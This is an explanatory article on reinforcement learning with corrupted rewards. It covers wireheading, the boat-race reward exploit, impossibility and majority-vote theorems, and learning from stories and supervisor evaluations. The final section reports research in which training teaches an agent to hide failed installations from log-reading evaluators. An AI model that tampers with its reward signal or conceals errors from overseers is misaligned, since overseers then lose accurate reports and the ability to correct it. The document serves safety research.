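# Learning a reward function from supervisor evaluations and stories when feedback covers only some states

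## How an agent learns its reward, and why its own signal is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers choose a reward that should increase when the agent does what they want, such as cleaning a house or winning a boat race, and the agent learns from experience how to increase it.

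An agent's reward can be wrong because sensors can fail, scoring programs can have bugs, and people who assign scores can misjudge. An agent that learns its goal only from the reward cannot detect these errors, since a very good situation and a broken score can produce the same reading. Researchers are therefore interested in evidence from other sources. A supervisor can evaluate situations while the agent is somewhere the designers trust, such as a laboratory. Stories and other documents describe situations the agent is not in and give information about which conduct people find acceptable. How much this evidence can help depends on what goes wrong without it, and for simple models of an agent we can say fairly precisely what that is.

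### A robot in the shower

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot learning to keep a home in order. The robot steps into the shower, the water short-circuits its reward sensor, and the sensor jumps to its highest reading. Most of the subject's vocabulary can be explained with this example.

A *state* is a situation the robot can be in, such as standing in the shower or standing in the kitchen with the oven on. An *action* is something it can do there, such as walking to another room or staying put. A *policy* is the rule that picks the next action from everything the robot has recorded so far. The *true reward* of a state is how good that state is by the designers' intent, and the *observed reward* is the value the robot receives. The two are equal in the kitchen, but in the shower the observed reward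 is at its maximum while the true reward is zero or close to it. A state where the information about reward can be wrong, like the shower, is called *corrupt*.

The shower example is invented, but real agents have failed in the same way. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat racing game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, lists other such failures, including a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and might therefore close its eyes. Everitt and colleagues treat all of these as one problem, along with the more alarming case of wireheading, in which an intelligent agent takes over its own reward channel and sets the reading to maximum. In each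 case, the task is to earn a high true reward even though the reward data may be false.

An agent can correct for a noisy sensor by visiting a state many times and averaging the readings, because they scatter around the right value. A short-circuited sensor is a harder problem because it gives the same wrong value every time, so the robot learns nothing more by returning to the shower.

### Adding corruption to a decision process

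The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of landing in each state after each action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to every state. Everitt and colleagues add one ingredient, a corruption function C, and call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the agent in state s receives

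observed reward(s) = C_s(R(s)).

The subscript lets corruption differ from state to state. In the kitchen, C_s is the identity, so if the true reward is 0.6, the robot receives 0.6. In the shower, C_s turns every input into 1. The definition does not require corruption to be small or random. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small amount, but dropped the idea because all their examples violate it.

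The robot does not know T, R or C. At most, it knows a class of environments that includes its own. It records the states it visits, the actions it takes and the rewards it observes. The record never includes the true rewards, which the designers care about.

To score an agent in this setting one needs a measure that uses true reward. *Regret* is the usual choice. Let G_t(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect over t steps in environment μ. Then

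regret(μ, π, t) = max over π′ of G_t(μ, π′) − G_t(μ, π),

which is the shortfall against the best policy for someone who knew the environment from the start. If the robot spends 100 steps in the shower at true reward 0, while the kitchen offered 0.8 a step, its regret is 80. The *worst-case regret* of a policy is its largest regret over all the environments in the class.

Regret compares a learning agent with a fully informed one. When rewards are uncorrupted, some algorithms for ordinary decision processes have regret that grows more slowly than time, so their regret per step shrinks towards zero. When rewards are corrupt, agents often cannot reach zero regret per step.

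### Why the error never comes to light

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only by being in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*. If the shower's observed reward is too high, the robot gets no evidence from other states that would correct it. Errors in the other direction also persist, because an excellent state with a dead sensor shows 0 on every visit and the robot has no reason to go back.

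The two errors don't do equal harm, though, because the agent searches for high readings and is drawn to overrated states. That is how training pushed the boat into its lagoon and kept it there.

Everitt and colleagues show the effect in a small grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal squares have a true reward of 0.9, and the empty squares give 0.1. They ran Q-learning 100 times for a million steps each. This standard algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With four goal squares, it collected an average observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. With one goal square, the averages were almost the same (0.923 and 0.009). The agent stayed on the corrupt square, leaving only because the algorithm takes a random action one time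 in ten.

### The mirror-image theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy, however clever, can do well without some assumption about how rewards go wrong. Their short proof shows why the problem is difficult.

Take any environment μ, with true reward function R and corruption function C. Build its mirror image μ⁻ by turning the true rewards upside down, R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s), and by adjusting the corruption to match, C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). In the mirror world the robot observes

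C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

which is exactly what it observes in the original. The two worlds therefore generate the same records with the same probabilities, and any policy behaves identically in both. Yet whatever is good in one is bad in the other. If a policy collects total true reward G over t steps in μ, it collects t − G in μ⁻.

Let M be the largest total true reward that any policy could collect in μ, and m the smallest. The policy's regret in μ is M − G. In the mirror world the best possible total is t − m, so the regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. If we choose μ to be the environment where M − m is largest, then M − m is also the worst regret that any policy could suffer. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half that amount. The theorem requires the class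 to contain every reward function and every corruption function, which guarantees that it includes the mirror world.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. In one possible world, the designers wanted it to bake and showering is worthless. In another, the reverse is true. Over 100 steps, a robot that always bakes has regret 0 in the first world and 100 in the second, and a robot that always showers has regret 100 in the first and 0 in the second. A robot that splits its time evenly has regret 50 in both, and no policy can guarantee less. The problem gets worse with more rooms. If ten rooms all show a reward of 1, there is some room where the robot spends at most a tenth of its time, and its observations can't rule out that this room is the only good one. If it is, the robot's regret is at least 90% of the maximum.

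We can dismiss the second world because everybody knows that showers are not what house robots are for. But that is knowledge about the designers, and the robot can't get it from the reward signal, so it has to come from somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, there is no connection left between what the agent observes and what is true. The theorem is useful because it shifts the question to which assumptions are reasonable.

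### Reward as evidence

They propose two assumptions. First, the designers may have made some states *safe*, meaning that the information the agent receives there is known to be correct. The standard example is a controlled laboratory. Second, at most q of the remaining states, called *risky*, are corrupt.

The next result also assumes a deliberately easy environment. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Real tasks seldom let an agent stay where it likes, but because the result is negative, these easy conditions only strengthen it.

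The agent is also more sophisticated than a plain reinforcement learner, which maximises observed reward and so ends up in the shower. This agent treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward. It starts with a probability for every environment in the class, updates these probabilities as observations come in, and chooses the policy with the highest expected *true* reward. If its evidence makes it likely that the shower is corrupt, it stays out, however high the reading. It has no reason to tamper with its sensor, since a false reading does not increase the true reward.

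It doesn't, at least not in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues prove that for n risky states there is a class of environments, satisfying all the assumptions above, in which both agents suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step. As rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is nearly as bad as regret can be. (The shorter version that Everitt and colleagues published in conference proceedings has the number of all states in place of n. The proof gives the number of risky ones.)

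In the construction with n = 10, the ten risky states show observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Every state is one move away from every other, and at most two are corrupt. The safe states all have a true reward of 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by staying in them. Suppose the agent visits every state and settles on the one that shows 1.0. In another environment in the same class, that state has a true reward of 0.1, and the risky state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. The other eight risky states show their true rewards. The observations are the same, so the agent makes the same choice and collects 0.1 per step forever, while an informed agent collects 1.0, which gives an average regret of 0.9.

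An agent that distrusts the top reading does no better. Suppose it prefers the state that shows 0.7. Then the class includes an environment where that state is the bad one and the state that shows 0.1 is again the best. Whichever reading the agent prefers, two corrupt states are enough to make it fail, even if they are a tiny proportion of the total. With 1,000 risky states, two of them corrupt, the regret is 0.999.

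The proof requires the agent's initial probabilities to produce one clear favourite in at least one environment after the agent has seen every state. Almost all possible initial probabilities meet this condition, though some very evenly balanced ones do not.

The theorem establishes that a bad environment exists, but an agent with sensible starting beliefs could do well in most of the others. If corruption struck states at random, two corrupt states in a thousand would rarely include the agent's favourite. Everitt and colleagues reply that corruption in practice does not look random. In the shower and lagoon examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, because it seeks high readings and a broken sensor is a good source of them. This seems right for an agent that maximises observed reward. It is less obvious for an agent that uses reward as evidence, since much depends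 on how well its starting beliefs describe the ways sensors break. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that such an agent will do well, and using reward as evidence is not enough by itself for the agent to identify which of its evidence is false.

Making the agent maximise its observed reward less strictly is a partial remedy that needs no new information. Everitt and colleagues adopt Jessica Taylor's idea of a *quantilising* agent, which picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the easy-environment assumptions, with a well-chosen threshold, its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))², where q is the number of corrupt states and N is the total number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06.

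In the grid with four goal squares, the quantilising agent collected an average true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.009 for Q-learning. With a single goal square, its average fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, and individual runs varied enormously. This is to be expected, because the agent chooses at random among squares that appear to give high reward. It still cannot tell the corrupt square from the good ones, so it does well only when most of the squares it chooses from are good.

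### Three sources from outside the state

The robot has no way to learn about the shower when it is not in the shower. Everitt and colleagues identify three proposals that would give it one, and they prove that an agent can recover the true reward from evidence gathered elsewhere if that evidence comes from enough states or from safe ones.

In the oldest approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent observes somebody's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. This reverses the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a known reward. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also identified its main difficulty, that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.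 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the task as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. It also keeps the robot from adopting the human's desires as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee without starting to want coffee itself.

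*Learning values from stories* means inferring what is good or acceptable from narratives that describe events, actions and outcomes. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed it in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), a paper for a February workshop in Phoenix. Their system is called Quixote. According to their university's announcement, Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), they turned to stories because there is no "user manual" for being human. News reports, novels and fairy tales come closest to one. Stories can also teach a robot about situations it is not in, so it can learn about showers without being in the bathroom.

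Supervisor evaluations are the third source. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, crediting an earlier informal essay by one of its authors, defines *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* as ordinary reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the time steps or episodes, though all of them count towards its performance. The original motivation was that careful human judgements, such as whether an office is really clean, take time, so the agent should need few of them and learn when quicker signs, such as visible dirt, can replace them. Everitt and colleagues consider a version in which a human occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. They value it instead because the agent need not be in the situation being evaluated. For example, a robot in the kitchen, where its sensor is dry, can ask how good showering is.

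## When evidence from other states is enough to learn the true reward

A robot in the kitchen can ask how good showering is, but the answer may be wrong because feedback given in the kitchen could be corrupt too. The robot can guard against this by asking in several rooms and comparing the answers. Everitt and colleagues worked out how many rooms it needs. They proved that an agent can learn the true reward of every state, including the corrupt ones, if it can learn about each state from one trusted state or from enough untrusted ones.

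### Reports about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s receives only the observed reward of s. With *decoupled feedback*, it receives a randomly chosen state s′, which may be s itself, and R̂_s(s′), the reward of s′ as reported in s. If the agent has no way to learn about s′ while in s, the report is blank, which Everitt and colleagues write as #.

The robot in the kitchen might receive the pair (shower, 0), then (hall, 0.3), then (garden, #), where # marks a blank report. A report about a state s′ is false when it gives a reward other than the true reward R(s′). Each state has its own set of reports, so the report about the shower can be 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower itself. The reports do not change over time, so a robot that asks about the shower twice in the kitchen gets the same answer, and it learns more about the shower only by asking in another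 room. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report is blank except the one about the current state.

An *observation graph* shows which states provide information about which others. It has a point for each state and an arrow from s to s′ whenever the report about s′ in s is not blank. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every point has one arrow, which loops back to the point itself. The *observing set* of s′ contains all the states with an arrow into s′:

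observing set of s′ = {s : R̂_s(s′) ≠ #}.

If the robot can learn about the shower while in the kitchen, the hall or the shower itself, the shower's observing set has three members.

### Which reports can be wrong

Decoupled feedback still requires assumptions, because the agent cannot distinguish a world where every report is true from one where every report is false in a consistent way. The mirror-image theorem therefore still applies, so Everitt and colleagues adapt their two earlier assumptions. The first is that every report made in a safe state is either true or blank. The second is that at most q of the risky states are corrupt, and every report made in the other risky states is either true or blank.

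Under these assumptions, whether a report is false depends on where the robot receives it, not on what it is about. The assumptions fit a faulty sensor well. A wet sensor can garble anything the robot hears in the shower, including an evaluation of the kitchen, while a dry sensor in the kitchen delivers a correct evaluation of the shower. They fit poorly when the supervisor mistakenly thinks robots should shower, because the robot would then receive a wrong evaluation of the shower in every room.

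A corrupt state can also give some true reports, because the definition allows false reports but doesn't require them. For example, a room might give true reports about everything except the shower.

### The condition and its proof

Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a policy that learns the entire true reward function in a finite expected time if every state s′ meets at least one of these conditions:

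- its observing set contains a safe state;
- its observing set contains more than 2q states.

The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which they call a *communicating* environment.

The proof has two cases. If the observing set of s′ contains a safe state, the agent goes there, waits for the report about s′ and believes it. Otherwise at least 2q + 1 states observe s′, and the agent collects a report from each. At most q states are corrupt, so at most q of these reports are false. The remaining reports, at least q + 1 of them, are true and therefore all give the same number. No false number can appear q + 1 times, so the agent takes the number that does. The agent can use this majority vote without knowing which states are corrupt.

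If q = 3, for example, seven observing states are enough, because at worst three of them give the same false number and four give the true one. With six, the reports could split three against three.

If we set q to 0, the second condition requires only one observing state. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) studies this case for a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options, where arrows in a graph show which other options' results each choice reveals. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) extends this to decision processes, with arrows between state-action pairs. These observations are truthful, so a single arrow into an option is enough to learn about it, and the shape of the graph affects only how quickly the learner improves. When the learner always sees the result of the option it chose, its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. When it has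 to choose one option to find out about another, regret can grow in proportion to T^(2/3). Allowing q corrupt states raises the number of arrows that guarantees an answer from 1 to 2q + 1.

### Two rooms

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the smallest possible case. Suppose a house has two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, and each has a true reward of 0 or 1. The robot knows that at most one room is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the hall's reward first and the kitchen's second. Everitt and colleagues give the first two rows, and the last two follow from the same reasoning.

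| Feedback | Reports in the hall | Reports in the kitchen | True rewards still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled, same reports | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Decoupled, reports differ about the hall | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled, reports differ about both rooms | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |

With ordinary feedback, suppose the robot reads 0 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen. At most one reading can be false, so the robot can rule out only a true reward of 1 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen. With decoupled feedback, it can get readings for both rooms from each room. If both sets of readings give 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt.

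Each observing set here has two members and q is 1, so neither set is larger than 2q and the house fails the theorem's condition. The robot still gets the answer when the two rooms agree, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The robot needs q + 1 matching reports, or two in this case, because q + 1 reports can't all be false. Having 2q + 1 reports guarantees that at least q + 1 will match, whatever the corrupt states report. If the rooms disagree about the hall, as in the third row, the robot has one report for each answer and no third room to break the tie.

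If any q states can be corrupt in any way, this guarantee is impossible with fewer observing states. Suppose 2q risky states and no safe ones observe a state, and half report that it is worth 1 while the other half report 0. The state could be worth 1, with the states that report 0 corrupt, or worth 0, with the states that report 1 corrupt. These two possible environments both have q corrupt states and produce the same observations, so no method can tell them apart.

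Control engineers use the same threshold when reconstructing the condition of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, from several sensors when an attacker controls s of them. According to *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018), this is possible if and only if the readings would still determine the system's condition after the removal of any 2s sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) adds that reconstruction therefore always fails if the attacker controls half of the sensors or more. In both fields, the factor of two arises because two rival explanations of the data can each hold if a different set of q sources is false. Together these sets can contain 2q sources, so it takes one more source to decide between the explanations.

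### A hundred states, ten of them out of the supervisor's reach

Suppose an agent has 100 states, and up to three of the risky ones are corrupt. One state is a safe laboratory, where a supervisor evaluates 90 of the 100 states. Because safe reports are always true, the agent can learn the true rewards of these 90 from the laboratory alone. This would hold even if up to 30 risky states were corrupt.

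The supervisor never evaluates the other ten states. Each of them needs at least seven observing states to guarantee that the agent learns its true reward. With four to six, the agent learns the true reward if at least four reports match, and whether they do depends on which states are corrupt. With three or fewer, the agent cannot be sure from those reports alone, because they could all be false.

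If the agent can learn about each of the ten unevaluated states only by going there, it faces the same problem in those states as an agent with only the ordinary reward signal. Suppose the best of the 90 evaluated states has a true reward of 0.6, and one of the ten shows a reading of 1.0. The agent could lose 0.6 per step if it moves there and the reading is false, or 0.4 per step if it stays away and the reading is true. Another of the ten that shows 0.1 could also be the best state of all. The evaluations still help, because an agent that can stay in the 0.6 state never needs to lose more than 0.4 per step.

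Now suppose the agent can also hear stories in seven risky states, and the stories in each one describe all ten states that the supervisor missed. The same seven states can then serve as the observing states the agent needs for each of the ten. It needs 70 reports in total, and a majority vote on each state gives the true reward.

The agent can sometimes manage with fewer than seven rooms with stories, because it can check some reports against the supervisor's evaluations. Suppose the supervisor gave showering a reward of 0, but a story in the garage implies a reward of 1. The garage must be corrupt, so the agent can ignore everything it hears there. At most two other states are corrupt, so five more observing states are enough, which makes six rooms including the garage. Everitt and colleagues mention this method of identifying and excluding corrupt states one by one, and say it allows a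 theorem with slightly weaker conditions. The method works only if a corrupt state gives a false report that the agent can check. If the corrupt rooms give false reports only about the ten missed states, the agent may need all seven rooms.

A tie is still informative. If six observing states split three against three, three of them must be corrupt. Since at most three states can be corrupt, the agent can trust every report it receives in any other state.

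### How long it takes to collect the reports

The agent doesn't know at first how its actions move it around, so it has to find the observing states before it can compare their reports. Everitt and colleagues prove their result with the simplest method available, a random walk, in which the agent picks every action at random. They show that the expected time to collect all the reports is at most

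4D|A|^(2D)|S|³

steps, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. D is the *diameter* of the environment, which measures how far apart states are. For each pair of states we take the expected time of the fastest policy for getting from one to the other, and D is the largest of these times.

With ten states, two actions and a diameter of 3, the bound is 768,000 steps, and we can follow the proof with these numbers:

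1. Some policy reaches a given state in 3 steps or fewer on average. A quantity that is never negative can be more than twice its average at most half of the time, so this policy arrives within 6 steps with a probability of at least 1/2.
2. An agent that picks between two actions at random makes the same six choices as this policy with probability 1/2⁶ = 1/64. In any stretch of six steps, it therefore reaches the state with a probability of at least 1/128.
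3. On average it needs at most 128 such stretches, which is 768 steps.
4. When it arrives, it receives a report about one of the ten states at random. It needs ten visits on average to get the report it wants, or 7,680 steps.
5. There are 100 combinations of a state to stand in and a state to hear about, which makes 768,000 steps.

The last step adds up 100 searches, but the agent runs them all at the same time, so the true figure is lower. The exponent is a bigger problem, because increasing the diameter from 3 to 10 raises the bound to about 42 billion steps, even though the house still has only ten states.

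This exponential growth comes from the random walk. An agent that plans its route does much better, as Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, showed. Their algorithm marks the states that still need visits as goals and plans the shortest route to one of them. Where it has too little experience to know the effect of an action, it makes an optimistic guess. When it reaches a goal or has gathered enough new data on the way, it plans again. To collect B samples in an environment that it does not know in advance, it needs about

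BD + D^(3/2)|S|²|A|

steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In the ten-state house, the agent needs about 30 visits to each state on average to receive all ten reports there, so B is about 300. The formula gives about 1,900 steps for a diameter of 3 and about 9,300 for a diameter of 10. The omitted factors would increase both numbers, but the exponential term has gone. In the worst case any method needs a number of steps proportional to BD, so there is not much room to improve the first term.

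### From known rewards to low regret

Learning the true reward is useful only if the agent then acts on it. Everitt and colleagues show that if the observation graph meets the theorem's condition, the average regret of the agent that uses reward as evidence falls towards zero over time. With ordinary feedback, the same agent could do almost as badly as possible.

In the earlier example with ten risky states, two of them corrupt, this agent settled on the wrong state. If it could learn about each state from five others, at least three of the five reports would give the true value, and it could find the best state by taking the majority value for each.

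The proof has two stages. First, Everitt and colleagues construct a comparison policy that walks at random until it has learned the true rewards and then switches to UCRL2, an algorithm for ordinary decision processes that Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010. UCRL2 keeps a range of plausible values for everything it is unsure about and acts as if the most favourable ones were true. Its regret after T steps is on the order of D|S|√(|A|T) (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020, *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*). The random walk adds a fixed amount of regret, at most 1 per step. UCRL2 also has a small chance of failing, which Everitt and colleagues set so that it adds at most √T. All three terms grow more slowly than T, so the total regret divided by T shrinks to zero.

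The second stage compares this policy with the agent itself. The agent chose the policy with the highest expected true reward under its starting beliefs, so no other policy has lower regret when averaged over all the environments, weighted by those beliefs. If the agent's regret in one environment kept growing in proportion to time, that environment's contribution to the average would eventually exceed the comparison policy's entire average regret, because the agent gave the environment a nonzero probability at the start. This would contradict the agent's having chosen the policy with the lowest average regret.

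The guarantee concerns the long run. In the ten-state house with a diameter of 3, the proof bounds the comparison policy's average regret at about 0.25 per step after a billion steps and about 0.01 after a trillion. These are worst-case figures, and better analysis lowers them. Fruit and colleagues proved a bound on the order of √(DΓ|S||A|T) for a variant of UCRL2, where Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. If every action has at most two possible outcomes, the factor D|S|, which is 30 in this house, falls to about 8. The regret bound for the agent that weighs evidence also depends on its starting beliefs. If the agent gave its actual environment a probability of one in a thousand, its bound is a thousand times the comparison policy's.

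### Ordinary rewards and observed human actions

The ordinary reward signal meets this condition only if q is zero, because the observing set of each state contains only that state, and 1 must be greater than 2q. The theorem therefore applies only when every state is safe or no state is corrupt, and in both cases there is no corruption to correct.

Learning the true reward is harder with inverse reinforcement learning, where the evidence is observed human actions. If a person goes to the kitchen when they could have gone to the hall, then going to the kitchen leads to at least as much reward as going to the hall. This is information about other states, so the feedback is decoupled. But the agent sees only what the person does in the current state, which is evidence about states within a few steps. Everitt and colleagues conclude that observing sets will often be too small for a majority vote.

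Actions also provide relative information, but a vote needs numbers that can match. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, this means that we can give each state a bonus, add it when the person enters and subtract it when they leave, without changing the best behaviour. Suppose we add 5 for entering the kitchen and subtract 5 for leaving it. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, every round trip through the kitchen has the same total as before, and someone watching the person walk around the house could not tell that the rewards had changed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the observation graph for human actions informally. They leave open whether there is a general way to derive it, or a condition that applies to human actions directly.

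They give an example in which an agent that learns from human actions fails completely. Adapted to the robot's house, the example has a kitchen and a bathroom. The robot can go to either room or wait. If it waits in the kitchen, it stays there whatever the person does. If it waits in the bathroom, the person can signal "kitchen" or "bathroom", which affects the chance that the robot moves. The robot's perception in the bathroom may be faulty. Whenever it waits there, it sees the signal for "bathroom", but half of the time it ends up in the kitchen.

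Two explanations predict the same observations, however long the robot waits. In one, the person wants the robot in the bathroom, and the robot reads the signal correctly, but the signal keeps it there only half the time. In the other, the person wants it in the kitchen, the robot misreads the signal, and the true signal works half the time. If the robot considers misreading the signal less likely than reading it correctly, it will conclude that the person prefers the bathroom and stay there forever. If the second explanation is true, its regret is as high as possible.

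The observation graph shows why. The person can't affect what happens when the robot waits in the kitchen, so the kitchen provides no evidence about which room is better. All the evidence comes from the bathroom, which may be corrupt. Some safety researchers argued that an agent that learns from human actions has no motive to corrupt its data, since it uses the actions only as evidence. Others replied that a human action is a signal that depends on the reward, and that the agent is as exposed to false signals as any reinforcement learner. The example partly supports the second group, because an agent with no motive to corrupt its data can still end up in a state where all the evidence is false. But Everitt and colleagues needed a much more elaborate example than the short-circuited shower sensor to produce this failure. They accept that these agents may be less vulnerable, and call learning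 from human actions "a borderline case".

### Stories and supervisor evaluations

Stories can be about any state that words can describe, and an agent can hear them in many states. The observing set of a state therefore includes every state in which the agent has access to stories about it. Everitt and colleagues judge that these sets are realistically large enough to satisfy the majority condition for all states.

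The size of an observing set is the number of states in it, not the number of stories. A thousand stories heard in one room still come from one observing state, and they may all be false if that room is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state where every story it receives is about its own greatness. Nothing in that state contradicts the stories. But an agent that has also heard stories in at least 2q other states will count this state only once, and will reject what it heard there if the stories from the other states contradict it.

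Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare stories with human actions and with a person's judgments of which of two past events was better. The agent can learn about the future from human actions. It can learn only about the past from the judgments, although it can use them to check a situation that looked good before giving that situation a high value. Stories can describe the past, present or future, so the agent can use them to check reports about any state. In principle, a cleaning robot could learn from stories that switching off its cameras is bad before it ever tries doing so, even though it would see no dirt with them off.

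Supervisor evaluations satisfy the other condition. When the agent is back in the laboratory, a supervisor can evaluate any situation, so the observing set of every state can contain a safe state. This puts the agent in a stronger position, because it needs only one report per state and does not need to know q. But it relies entirely on the designers, who must be right that the laboratory is safe. The supervisor must also evaluate every state the agent needs to know about, or other sources must cover the rest.

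Everitt and colleagues conclude that ordinary rewards and observed human actions are unlikely to solve the problem of sensor corruption completely, but that stories and supervisor evaluations can solve it "under reasonably realistic assumptions". However, they note that an ordinary reinforcement learner is often much easier to build than an agent that learns from human actions, which may in turn be easier to build than one that learns from stories or careful evaluations.

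They expect agents that combine sources to be the safest. People learn what to value from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements, and no one source has to cover everything. The condition applies to each state separately, so an agent can rely on the laboratory for one state and on a vote among stories for another, as in the example with 100 states. If four states observe a given state through stories and three others observe it through a different source, its observing set has seven members, provided the agent can compare the values from all seven.

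## Errors and gaps that the theorem does not cover

The majority vote protects the robot against faulty sensors, because a sensor that fails in one room may work in the others. It does not protect against mistakes in the stories or in the supervisor's judgement, because the robot receives the same mistake in every room.

### Mistakes that every room repeats

Suppose the robot must learn the reward for breaking down a locked bedroom door when nobody answers. In real homes the person inside is nearly always asleep, so the true reward is 0. In stories someone behind the door is nearly always in danger, because people rarely write stories about someone who is just asleep. The robot can hear stories in seven rooms and knows that at most three have faulty sensors. All seven rooms give breaking down the door a reward of 1.

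No sensor has failed here, but a state counts as corrupt if any report in it is false. All seven rooms are therefore corrupt, and the robot is wrong to assume that at most three are. This does not contradict the theorem, because its conditions do not hold in this house. But the robot cannot detect the error, since a unanimous vote for the wrong answer looks the same to it as a unanimous vote for the right one.

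How much a vote helps depends on whether the rooms make their mistakes independently. Suppose each room has a 20% chance of giving the wrong reward. If the errors are independent, four or more of the seven rooms are wrong only about 3% of the time. If all the stories come from one publisher and are right or wrong together, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, even with seven hundred rooms. The proof still holds if we count independent sources instead of rooms, and 2q + 1 sources are enough when at most q of them are wrong. But then somebody has to work out which stories are independent, and stories from one culture are often retellings of one another.

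A mistaken supervisor can do more damage, because the robot accepts a single report from the laboratory without requiring other rooms to agree. The mistake can also make the robot reject correct evidence, since it can use the laboratory's evaluations to identify corrupt rooms. If the supervisor wrongly gives showering a reward of 1 and a story in the garage correctly implies 0, the robot will conclude that the garage is corrupt and ignore everything else it hears there. It can detect a problem only if more than q rooms contradict the supervisor. With q = 3, four rooms that disagree with the laboratory can't all be corrupt, so at least one of the robot's assumptions must be false. But the robot can't tell whether the supervisor is wrong, the stories share an error, or the limit of three was too low.

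Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that stories and evaluations may contain systematic errors or biases, depending on how people select the stories and make the evaluations. They think mistaken evaluations are "likely better analysed under different assumptions", but suggest that combining sources may help manage these errors. This is plausible where the sources are wrong about different things. For example, novels may misrepresent what people usually do behind locked doors, but a supervisor who has lived in a house knows that they are usually asleep.

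### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can also make the same mistake because they all lack the same information. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes gave the hand a good score when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball.

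Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the theory of such errors for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots. People compare two pieces of behaviour and choose the better one, and the learning system infers a reward that would explain their choices. In the standard model, an evaluator prefers behaviour s to behaviour s′ with probability

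σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))),

where G is the total reward, β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better option, and σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 1/2. Each difference in reward gives a different probability, so with enough choices the system can work out G up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. All of this assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who sees only a log file, for example, and judges it by the average reward of the events that could have produced it.

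In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs two pieces of software. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the agent has added a command that discards error messages. The log then contains nothing about the second program, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −7. An evaluator who thinks the two explanations equally likely will value the silent log at −3.5. That is better than −5, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors, although a hidden failure is the worst of the three outcomes. The visible error scores higher only if the evaluator thinks the probability of hiding is above 5/7, or about 71%. When Lang and colleagues simulated their version of the example, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where their theory predicted.

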